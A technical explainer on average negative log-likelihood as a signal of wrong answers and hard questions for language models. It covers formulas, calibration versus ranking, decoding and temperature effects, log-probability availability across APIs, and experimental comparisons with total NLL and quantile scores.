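# Average negative log-likelihood as a difficulty signal for language model outputs

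## What the score is and what it is asked to measure

Average negative log-likelihood, or average NLL, measures how probable an answer was according to the language model that wrote it. It uses the probabilities the model assigned to each token of the answer during generation, so it needs neither a second answer nor labelled data. Developers use it to guess which answers are wrong and which questions are hard, often so they can pass the hard ones to a more expensive model. A high value means that the model assigned a low probability to its own answer. Only experiments can show whether it also means that the answer is wrong or the question is hard.

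### From token probabilities to one number

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results add up to one. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

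Write $p_t$ for the probability the model gave to the token at position $t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens has the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T .$$

Products of many numbers below one become tiny very quickly, so practitioners work with logarithms. The log-probability of a token is $\ln p_t$, which is zero for a token the model gave probability one and falls without limit as the probability shrinks. Three quantities follow from it:

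$$\text{total NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t, \qquad \text{average NLL} = \frac{\text{total NLL}}{T}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average NLL}} .$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693, so the total NLL is 1.02, the average is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. The last token accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The whole answer has a probability of 0.36. The cube root of that, 0.71, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the reciprocal of the perplexity. A fair die with $k$ faces has a perplexity of $k$, so 1.41 puts a typical token between a certain outcome (1) and a fair coin toss (2).

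Exponentiating preserves order, so perplexity and average NLL rank any set of answers identically. Total NLL can rank them differently when their lengths differ. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) give the usual reason for dividing by length, that distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than those over short ones.

Papers name these quantities inconsistently, so anyone comparing published results has to check the formulas first. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) uses "maximum sequence probability", or MSP, for total NLL. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) uses MSP for "maximum softmax probability", the top probability at a single token. *From token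 probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of the negated average NLL.

Entropy differs from average NLL, though people often mention them together. *LPDS* (2026) distinguishes perplexity, which depends on the probability of the tokens that actually appear, from entropy, which depends on how widely the model spread its probability over all the candidates. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, its NLL is 0.69 whether the other half is on one token or spread evenly over five hundred. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 3.80 in the second.

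### The model's own text and reference text

The same formula has an older and more familiar use, on text the model did not write. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how training adjusts a model to minimise $-\log P(y \mid x)$ on text from a corpus. Researchers then compute perplexity on held-out text and prefer the model with the lower figure. In both cases a lower value is better, because the text is fixed and the model has to predict it.

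That reading does not apply to the model's own output. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and a model puts probability 0.7 on "Sydney" and 0.2 on "Canberra", each of them one token for simplicity. Greedy decoding emits "Sydney", with an NLL of 0.36. The NLL of the reference answer, "Canberra", is 1.61. This higher value reflects the mistake because it is computed on the correct answer, which is not used in scoring the model's output. A model stuck in a loop can even have an average NLL near zero, because it repeats one phrase with probability close to one.

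Papers on difficulty compute the score on either a reference answer or the model's own output. *ZPD Detector* (2026), which presents a method for choosing training examples, feeds the model a reference answer token by token, computes the average NLL and treats examples with high values as hard. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) has the model write 20 solutions to each problem at temperature 0.7 and averages their perplexities. A result about one version of the score is weak evidence about the other. From here on, average NLL means the score on the model's own output.

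### Where the idea comes from

Using a classifier's own probability as a warning is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the optimal rule for a pattern recogniser that may decline to decide, which is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful an error is relative to a rejection. The rule assumes correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper with results on remote-sensing images, showed that it is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. The same problem arose for sequences in speech recognition and machine translation. According to Malinin and Gales, earlier work in both fields mostly trained a separate error detector on top of the main system, which required correctness labels for individual tokens.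 They instead derived scores from the sequence probabilities, without such labels, and published baselines for detecting errors in English–French and English–German translation and in English speech recognition. Gupta and colleagues later applied Chow's rule to language models. Their "Chow-Sum" and "Chow-Average" scores are total and average NLL with the sign reversed, and a threshold on either determines whether to keep a small model's answer or use a larger model instead.

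### Four readings of one number

In Chow's setting, the classes are a fixed list and exactly one is right, so if the probabilities are correct, one minus the top probability is the chance of a mistake. For generated text, the probabilities are not guaranteed to give the chance of a mistake. People interpret average NLL as the model's surprise at its own text, its uncertainty about the answer, the chance that the answer is wrong, or the difficulty of the question, and any of these can be high when another is low.

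Of the four, the score directly measures only surprise. In information theory, an event's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and average NLL is the mean surprisal of the answer's tokens. Surprise in this sense does not imply that the model feels anything or that the answer is true or false.

Average NLL is computed from one answer, whereas uncertainty depends on the whole range of answers the model might have given. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" expresses confidence in that reply alone, while measuring uncertainty requires the distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other plausible reply. The two are mathematically related, since Malinin and Gales estimate the entropy over whole sequences by sampling several outputs and averaging their length-normalised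 NLLs. The score for a single sampled answer is that estimate with a sample of one, but a greedy answer is not a random draw, so its score is not an estimate of this kind.

Wording is a second reason that average NLL may not match difficulty. A model might divide its probability evenly among "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Its phrasing is then hard to predict although its answer is not in doubt, and average NLL includes this uncertainty about phrasing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled responses that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups, but it requires generating extra responses.

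The type of question can also make the score too high or too low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that when a question has several valid answers, correct responses get higher uncertainty scores, which overlap more with those of wrong responses. When a question is ambiguous, the model can adopt one interpretation and answer with high probability, so the scores stay below those of wrong answers even though the ambiguity is unresolved.

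The chance that an answer is wrong depends on the correct answer, which is outside the model. Ma and colleagues distinguish confidence, the probability that the final answer is correct given the question and the response, from sequence likelihood, $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the text. They explain that the two can diverge after a mistake in the working, because the final answer can be highly probable when it follows from that mistake. They also point out that training optimises next-token prediction and does not require the model to estimate whether a finished answer is right. Reading average NLL as a sign of error therefore assumes that low-probability text and wrong answers tend to occur together. That assumption is plausible and often true to a useful degree, but it does not follow from the definition of average NLL.

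Difficulty is further away still, because it concerns more than one solver. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define it as the share of a reference group of models that get a question wrong:

$$\widehat{D}_M(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ that fail problem } p}{\text{number of models in } M} .$$

Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models in the group, correctly answered a mathematics problem with a difficulty of 0.75, meaning that six of the eight missed it. A perfect detector of Qwen3-8B's errors would have correctly marked that answer as safe, but this would not have shown that the problem was hard for most of the group. Sometimes a model instead lacks a fact that the others have, and misses a problem that most of them answer correctly. Difficulty depends on which models are in the group, so "hard" has a fixed meaning only for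 a specified group.

### Ranking answers and stating a probability

A score meant to catch wrong answers can succeed in two separate ways, which researchers measure with different statistics.

The first statistic, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a radiology paper, interprets the area in the same way, as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It also notes that the Wilcoxon statistic, which was already well studied, estimates the same quantity.

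A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Average NLL is not a probability, so it has to be converted to one before its calibration can be measured this way. The obvious conversion is $e^{-\text{average NLL}}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

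Here is an invented set of six answers:

| Answer | Average NLL | Converted to a confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.98 | yes |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |
| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | yes |
| E | 0.16 | 0.85 | no |
| F | 0.22 | 0.80 | no |

Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs. The wrong answer has the higher average NLL in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, which is good. The calibration is very poor, since the average confidence is 0.90 and only half the answers are right. With bins one-tenth wide, A to D fall in the top bin, which has an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.75. E and F fall in the next bin down, which has an average confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of zero. The expected calibration error is 0.40.

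Subtracting 0.40 from every confidence would lower the average to 0.50, the true share of right answers, without changing any of the nine comparisons. The AUROC would therefore stay the same, as it does under any strictly increasing conversion of the scores. A score of 0.5 for all six answers would be perfectly calibrated on this set but would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Real models show the same split. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability of the token that stated the chosen option, which is in effect an average NLL over one token. Most were clearly overconfident, but for the ten most accurate models, the probability separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and prompt wording.

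Published calibration errors also need more careful interpretation than published AUROCs, because they depend on how NLL is converted to confidence and on the questions used. With the geometric mean over the full response, Ma and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which it solved 82%. On the harder GSMHard, where it solved 35%, the error was 0.32. Hobelsberger and colleagues converted total NLL differently, cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest to run from zero to one. On yes/no questions, their small Llama model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 59% and an accuracy of 79%. A different rescaling would have changed the average confidence without changing the ranking of the answers.

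## Getting token probabilities and computing the average

Computing average NLL takes one generation and a few lines of arithmetic. The result depends on which tokens the developer counts, how the model picked them, and whether the software reports each probability before or after adjusting it for sampling.

### The procedure

The developer requests an answer and, in the same call, the log-probability of every token in it. The rest is filtering and averaging:

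```
response = generate(prompt, return_logprobs = true)   # one generation
kept = []
for token in response.tokens:
    if token is a special or template token: skip it
    if scoring the final answer only
       and token belongs to the reasoning trace: skip it
    add token.logprob to kept                         # the chosen token
if kept is empty: return "no score"
average_nll = -sum(kept) / length(kept)
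```

Many services also list the most probable alternatives at each position. The average needs only the token that appears in the text, and Google's *Content generation parameters* warns that this may not be the top candidate. Averaging the top candidates of a sampled answer would include tokens that the model never wrote.

Some software adds up or averages the token log-probabilities for the developer. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, returns an output's total log-probability and its token IDs, which are enough to compute the average over every token. Google's response format has a field, avgLogprobs, for the average log-probability. Using this field saves little work, and the developer cannot remove unwanted tokens from the average.

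Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, then converted the average log-probability $\bar{\ell}$ to a number between zero and one with the formula $1/(1+e^{-(2\bar{\ell}+3)})$. An average NLL of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and an average NLL of 0.2 becomes 0.93. Nguyen chose the constants to centre the scale on typical values, so 0.93 does not mean the answer has a 93% chance of being right. The conversion does not change the ranking of answers.

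### Which tokens to count

A chat model's output contains tokens that are not part of its answer. The model ends its turn with a marker, and some models also put markers around their reasoning. The prompt may also require a set phrase such as "The final answer is". Models can usually predict these tokens almost perfectly, so counting them pulls the average towards zero. Suppose the answer is one token with probability 0.5, which has an NLL of 0.69. Including an end marker with probability 0.99 lowers the average to 0.35. If the set phrase adds four more tokens with probability 0.99 each, the average falls to 0.12, although the probability of the answer token is still 0.5.

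One reason to keep the end marker is that the probability of a complete answer, as opposed to the opening words of a longer one, includes the probability of stopping there. Keeping it barely affects the scores of long answers but can halve the score of a one-token answer, so the choice has to be the same for every answer in a comparison. An answer that hits the length limit has no end marker, and its score covers only a fragment. Most software returns a stop reason with the text, which identifies these cases.

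Preventing extra text is often easier than removing it. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, studied token probabilities on prompts such as a coin toss, and ended each prompt with "Respond only with the result" because any other text would have affected the probabilities. Finding the answer afterwards can fail surprisingly often, and the answer's log-probability can't be located until the answer is found. Nguyen used a pattern-matching rule to extract the chosen letter from replies to multiple-choice questions, with a second model as a fallback. The fallback handled 74% of the replies from Qwen-2.5-7B, 76% from Llama-3.1-8B and 97% from Mistral-7B.

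The choice of which tokens to average matters most for outputs with reasoning traces, because the trace is usually far longer than the answer. If a 500-token trace has an average NLL of 0.30 and the five-token answer after it has an average of zero, the average for the whole output is 0.297. If the answer's average is instead 1.0, a large value, the average for the whole output is 0.307. The combined average therefore reflects the trace almost entirely. Scoring only the answer has the problem that Ma and colleagues identified, since a mistake in the trace can make a wrong answer highly probable. A developer who stores the trace and answer averages separately can test both later.

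### What decoding does to the number

Average NLL and entropy are equal in expectation when the model samples from its unmodified distribution, which is the setting called temperature 1. Token $i$ then appears with probability $p_i$ and contributes $-\ln p_i$ when it does, so the expected contribution at that position is

$$\sum_i p_i \,(-\ln p_i) = H ,$$

which is the definition of entropy (in natural-log units; Toney-Wails and Wails use base 2, in which a fair coin has an entropy of 1 and not 0.69).

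Under greedy decoding, each token contributes $-\ln p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability at that step. This is the smallest of the values that the entropy averages, so it never exceeds the entropy. The two are equal only if every token with a non-zero probability is equally likely.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks the first token, which adds 0.22 to the total negative log-likelihood. Sampling adds 0.22 four times in five and 1.61 otherwise, for an average of 0.50, which is the entropy at that position. Scores from the two methods therefore need separate thresholds, and a sampled score can change between runs of the same question. Given the same preceding text, the greedy token's negative log-likelihood is never higher than the sampling average at that position. A whole greedy answer can still have a higher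 average than a sampled one, because the two texts diverge and the greedy one may reach positions where every continuation is improbable.

Other temperatures change the distribution itself. The software divides each logit by the temperature $\tau$ before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}} .$$

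At a temperature of 0.5, token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, then 0.94 and 0.06 after rescaling. If the software reports these adjusted values, the NLL of the more likely token falls from 0.22 to 0.06, even though the model and the text are the same.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, has a similar effect. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit $p$, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a limit of 0.9 removes the last and raises the first to 0.67, so its NLL falls from 0.51 to 0.41. The reduction is the same for every remaining token and cannot exceed $-\ln p$, which is 0.105 for a limit of 0.9. A low limit can distort the NLL much more. In the 0.8/0.2 case, a limit of 0.8 leaves a single token with probability one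 and an NLL of zero.

The table shows the results for the 0.8/0.2 choice. "Raw" values come from the distribution before any adjustment, and "adjusted" values come from the distribution the software sampled from.

| Decoding | NLL of likelier token, raw | NLL of likelier token, adjusted | Expected NLL, raw | Expected NLL, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
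| Temperature 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Temperature approaching zero | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

Adjusted values carry no information at a temperature near zero (last row), because every answer scores close to zero whenever each position has a single most probable token. Raw values avoid this problem, but they still vary with the settings (fourth column), because the settings determine which tokens are generated.

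Adjusting for temperature can also reverse the order of two answers, so no single correction factor can convert raw scores to adjusted ones. For example, one answer might be a token with probability 0.5 and one alternative, also at 0.5, while another is a token with probability 0.4 and sixty alternatives at 0.01 each. Their raw NLLs are 0.69 and 0.92, so the second answer looks less certain. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. The first NLL stays at 0.69 because the two candidates are tied, but the second drops to 0.04 because squaring nearly eliminates the sixty small alternatives.

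By default, vLLM reports raw log-probabilities. A reply in the user forum thread *How to get probs directly* points to the code that calculates them before applying temperature and top-p. vLLM's "processed_logprobs" mode, intended for reinforcement learning, returns the values after all adjustments. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* defines both temperature and log-probabilities but doesn't specify whether the log-probabilities are calculated before or after temperature is applied.

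If a service's documentation doesn't say whether it adjusts log-probabilities for temperature, a developer can check by requesting the log-probabilities of the two most probable tokens for the same prompt at temperatures 1 and 0.5. If the service adjusts them, the gap between the two values doubles at temperature 0.5 (from 1.39 to 2.77 for tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1). If it reports raw values, the gap stays the same apart from small numerical differences.

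### Which models return log-probabilities

In late 2026, the most capable commercial models mostly do not return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request can include log-probability settings only if its reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without a reasoning trace. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, do not, so they offer no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Where log-probabilities are available, OpenAI returns them for the tokens of the visible message, with up to 20 alternatives per position and sometimes fewer than requested.

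Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. It raises no error, so a program has to check for missing values itself. OpenAI's own interface can also omit log-probabilities without raising an error. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who tested GPT-5.1 found that requesting alternative tokens without also requesting log-probabilities produced a successful response with neither.

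Google dropped support for log-probabilities in its Gemini 3.X models. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, and Google's documentation describes 1 to 20 candidates per position. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models. The reply did not mention Gemini 4, so developers have to test that model themselves.

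Access to log-probabilities can disappear without much warning. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* described requests that worked one day and failed the next, and one reported the same failure on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 may not remain an option anyway, since Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a Google notice of 1 December 2026 about model deprecations and automatic routing involving that model.

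The limit of 20 alternatives affects entropy but not average NLL, which doesn't use alternatives. In 2025, Toney-Wails and Wails obtained the top 20 from OpenAI and DeepSeek and combined the remaining probability into one "other" token. They expected this to underestimate the entropy slightly, but the error can be large when the distribution has a long tail. In the earlier example, where one token has probability 0.5 and five hundred others share the rest, this method gives an entropy of 0.83 instead of 3.80.

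Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have none of these restrictions. The developer can read the whole distribution at every position, including those in the reasoning trace, and choose between raw and adjusted values. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested research agents built on three models and compared tasks using the log-probabilities of GPT-OSS-120B, the only open-weight one. The mean log-probability was −0.2 on tasks with a well-defined procedure and −0.27 on a group that included identifying molecules from their spectra, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76. An open-weight model can also score text from a closed model, but the result measures how predictable the text is to the open model, not the closed model's average NLL.

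### What "zero-cost" leaves out

Nguyen lists the cost of the score as $0, which is accurate for labels, training and extra generations. The saving is clearest compared with methods that sample several answers to each question. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported output and found that gathering the evidence these methods use often took most of the resources. Perplexity requires only the token probabilities of an answer the model has already produced.

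That answer still takes time to write. If the developer keeps it, the score adds almost nothing to the wait. If a low score sends the question to a larger model, the user waits for both answers and the first is wasted. Nguyen measured this delay for three small models and compared it with a self-assessment, in which the model indicates in a single token, before answering, whether it is confident of being right:

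| Model | Answer, then average | Self-assessment | Escalation share above which self-assessment saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.53 s | 0.46 s | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.76 s | 0.78 s | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.87 s | 0.77 s | 20% |

Nguyen describes the self-assessment as 3 to 10 times faster, while these averages give a range of 3.3 to 6.1. The last column is the self-assessment time divided by the answer time. Self-assessment delays every question a little but avoids writing answers that the system will discard, so it saves time only if the system escalates enough questions. The calculation assumes that both methods escalate the same share, and it ignores accuracy, which was lower for self-assessment. The absolute times would also differ on other hardware and with longer answers. Nguyen suggests using self-assessment as a quick first filter, then checking the average log-probability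 of the answers that get through.

For users of commercial models, the larger drawback may be the limited choice of model. Getting log-probabilities from the GPT-6 family means giving up both GPT-6 Astra and the reasoning trace, which could easily lose more correct answers than using the score would gain.

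## Average, total or least likely token

Averaging is one of several ways to turn a list of token log-probabilities into a single score. Two others are the total NLL and the NLL of the least likely token. All three scores come from the same generation, and they are equal for a one-token answer. For longer answers, they can rank two answers differently by how doubtful they are, and the score that performs best in experiments varies with the kind of output.

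### How length affects each score

The negative logarithm of a probability is never below zero, so adding a token almost always raises the total and never lowers it. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.99 each have a total NLL of 2.01, the same as a single token with probability 0.13. A long answer can therefore have a high total even if the model assigned a high probability to every token. Malinin and Gales divided the total by length to make long and short sequences comparable. The result is an amount per token, which is called a rate in information theory.

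Dividing by length has its own cost, because predictable tokens now pull the score down. Three invented answers show both effects:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Total NLL | Average NLL | NLL of least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four at 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| B | 39 at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 2.69 | 0.07 | 2.30 |
| C | 100 at 0.98 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A is the most doubtful answer by the average, but B is the most doubtful by both the total and the least likely token. Which ranking is better depends on what B's improbable token contributes to the answer. If it is the year in a sentence about someone's birth, the model was probably guessing, and it is reasonable to doubt B. If it is "sizeable" where the model could as easily have written "large", the low probability is very weak evidence that B is wrong.

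B's average also depends on how much predictable text surrounds the doubtful token. If B had nine tokens at 0.99 instead of 39, its average would be 0.24, slightly above A's, and with ten it would be 0.22, slightly below A's. The total has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when no token is doubtful. Every token in C has a probability of at least 0.98, yet C's total is more than twice A's.

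*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that normalising by length also means the scores no longer form a probability distribution. Suppose a model can give only three answers: a one-token answer with probability 0.5, and two two-token answers with probability 0.25 each. These probabilities add up to 1, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5 for each answer, and those means add up to 1.5. Dividing by length is a heuristic, so it needs experimental support.

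### The argument for the total

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue for leaving the total as it is, provided that it comes from the model's most likely answer. They derive it from the theory of scoring rules, which statisticians use to grade forecasts:

1. A scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened and returns a penalty. Here the forecast is a probability distribution over all possible answers. The rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty.
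2. The uncertainty of a model is then the penalty to expect when the model generates an answer and the rule scores the true distribution against it. Nobody knows the true distribution, so the theory averages over every plausible setting of the model's parameters. The result splits into two parts. One is the penalty to expect if the model's own distribution were the true one, and the other comes from doubt about the parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, which makes the part about parameters very hard to estimate, so the authors follow earlier work in keeping only the other part.
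3. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\ln P(y \mid x)$ and the expected penalty is the entropy over whole answers. Estimating it requires sampling many answers.
4. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the answer that occurs is the most likely one, $y^*$, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is $1 - P(y^* \mid x)$.
5. Whenever $1 - P(y^* \mid x)$ rises, so does $-\ln P(y^* \mid x)$, so the two rank questions identically. The second expression is the total NLL of the most likely answer.
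6. Finding $y^*$ exactly would mean searching every possible sequence of tokens. The total NLL of the greedy answer serves as the approximation, which the authors call G-NLL.

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers, the logarithmic rule gives an entropy of 0.90. The zero-one rule gives an uncertainty of 0.4, and the corresponding total NLL is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. The zero-one uncertainty depends only on the 0.6, so the most likely answer is enough to compute it.

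The derivation does not use answer length. Dividing by length would break step 5, because answers to different questions have different lengths and the division could change their order. The argument therefore supports the total but not the average, although both come from a single greedy answer.

The paper also gives a statistical reason for preferring the zero-one rule. Approximating the most likely answer's probability takes only one sample that is nearly as likely, whereas estimating the entropy depends on the whole spread of log-probabilities. Suppose that answers within one unit of the highest log-probability together have half the probability. The paper's bound then guarantees that six samples are enough to estimate the highest log-probability to within one unit, with 95% confidence. If the log-probabilities of all answers span 20 units, the corresponding bound for entropy requires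 738 samples. These are worst-case figures, and entropy estimates usually need far fewer samples, but the gap shows why ten samples can give a noisy entropy estimate. In simulations with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, greedy decoding usually gave a close estimate of the highest log-probability.

This argument falls short of error detection in two ways. First, $1 - P(y^* \mid x)$ is the chance that a fresh sample would differ from the most likely answer in any way, so it has the same problem with wording as average NLL. The paper describes a version that uses the most likely meaning instead of the most likely text, but it needs several generated answers. Second, step 2 drops the doubt about the parameters, which leaves out cases where the model has learned something false and states it with high probability.

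### How the total performed

Aichberger and colleagues tested the score on trivia questions (TriviaQA), elementary math problems (SVAMP) and questions people had typed into Google (NQ-Open). Six models answered each question twice, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. The researchers graded the short answers in two ways, by word overlap with the reference and with a Llama model as judge. They graded the full sentences with the judge alone.

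Averaged over all comparisons, the total NLL of one greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.721. The best of five competing methods, discrete semantic entropy, scored 0.707 using ten sampled answers per question. It groups the samples by meaning and uses only the sizes of the groups. The total came first in 10 of 12 comparisons on short phrases but in only 3 of 6 on full sentences. Its average lead of 0.014 is small, and the stronger practical result is that it did about as well with one answer as discrete semantic entropy did with ten.

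The decoding method also affected how well total NLL worked as an uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, greedy answers gave a clearly better score than answers sampled at several temperatures, and beam search answers gave a slightly better score than greedy ones. Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and returns the most probable one it finds, so it usually gets closer to $y^*$ than greedy decoding does. The authors conclude that a better approximation of the most likely answer gives a better uncertainty score.

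Their appendix supports that conclusion for short phrases only. Across all three datasets, the average AUROC was 0.709 with five beams and 0.721 with greedy decoding. Beam search did better in nine of the 12 comparisons on short phrases and worse in all six on full sentences, by 0.03 to 0.06. Some of this may be because beam search produces different answers, which changes the grades. Even so, there is no sign that getting closer to the most likely sentence helps detect wrong sentences.

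The same appendix compares the total with the average, using the same greedy answers. Taking means across the models and grading methods gives:

| Output | Average NLL | Total NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Full sentences | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| All 18 comparisons | 0.691 | 0.721 |

The total did best in every comparison. The choice hardly matters for short phrases, because the answers have only a few tokens each. For full sentences, the average was not much better than guessing. Using the average instead of the total would have reversed the headline result, since the average scored 0.691 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.707. It is therefore a mistake to cite this paper in support of average NLL.

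Aichberger and colleagues attribute the difference to the few improbable tokens in a sentence, which carry most of the information about errors. A sum preserves their contribution, while an average dilutes it with the many high-probability tokens as the sentence grows. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that a single unusual word can lower the length-normalised probability of an otherwise predictable answer too much. The two complaints concern different kinds of text. In a one-fact answer, the improbable token is often the fact. Huang and colleagues worked with long customer-support answers, where they argue that no small set of tokens decides whether the answer is correct.

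### Opposite errors in the same cascades

Before this work, Gupta and colleagues had found that neither the total nor the average negative log-likelihood was reliable. Their cascades paired a small and a larger model from FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models Google released in 2022. In French-to-English translation, using the total sent too many long outputs to the larger model, and using the average sent too many short ones.

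Length was a useful signal up to a point. The longest translations often repeated the same phrase until the output ended, and the larger model could improve on these. An ideal rule, based on the actual quality of both models' translations, also sent longer outputs to the larger model more often, but it depended less on length than the total did. The average was misleading because FLAN-T5's tokens became more predictable as an output went on. Long outputs had more of these predictable late tokens, so their averages looked better than those of short outputs.

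Each rule's score is the area under a curve of output quality against the share of questions sent on. The table shows the percentage difference between that score and the score for sending on questions at random, for four of the paper's 17 datasets. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives results for a trained rule.

| Dataset | Total | Average | Least likely token | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
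|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| Swahili questions | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| MNLI | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

On TriviaQA, using the total was worse than choosing at random, while the average helped a little. On the Swahili questions, the total helped and the average was worse than random. The TriviaQA percentages overstate the differences because the random baseline was only 0.084, and the total was worse than that by 0.011. Across all 17 datasets, the total beat the average on nine, lost on four and tied on four.

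These results are now mainly of historical interest. FLAN-T5 models are small and old, and the experiment measured whether a larger model would help rather than whether the answer was wrong. If both models miss a question, passing it to the larger one doesn't help. The results still show that the better summary can change from one dataset to the next, even with the same two models.

### Quantiles and the least likely token

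Gupta and colleagues used quantiles instead. A quantile is the value a given fraction of the way through an answer's token log-probabilities, sorted from lowest to highest. The 0 quantile is the log-probability of the least likely token, the 0.5 quantile is the median, and about four-fifths of the values are at or below the 0.8 quantile. In answer B above, the 0 quantile corresponds to a probability of 0.1, while the 0.4 and 0.8 quantiles both correspond to 0.99 and do not reflect the doubtful token.

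No fixed quantile was always best, because different quantiles detect different faults. In the translation data, the least likely token picked out repetitions and the "??" marks for unknown characters, while the 0.8 quantile mostly picked out short outputs. Many later tokens in a long output have probabilities close to one, so a poor 0.8 quantile usually means that the output is short and the model was uncertain about almost every token. The dataset determines which faults are common and which ones a larger model can fix.

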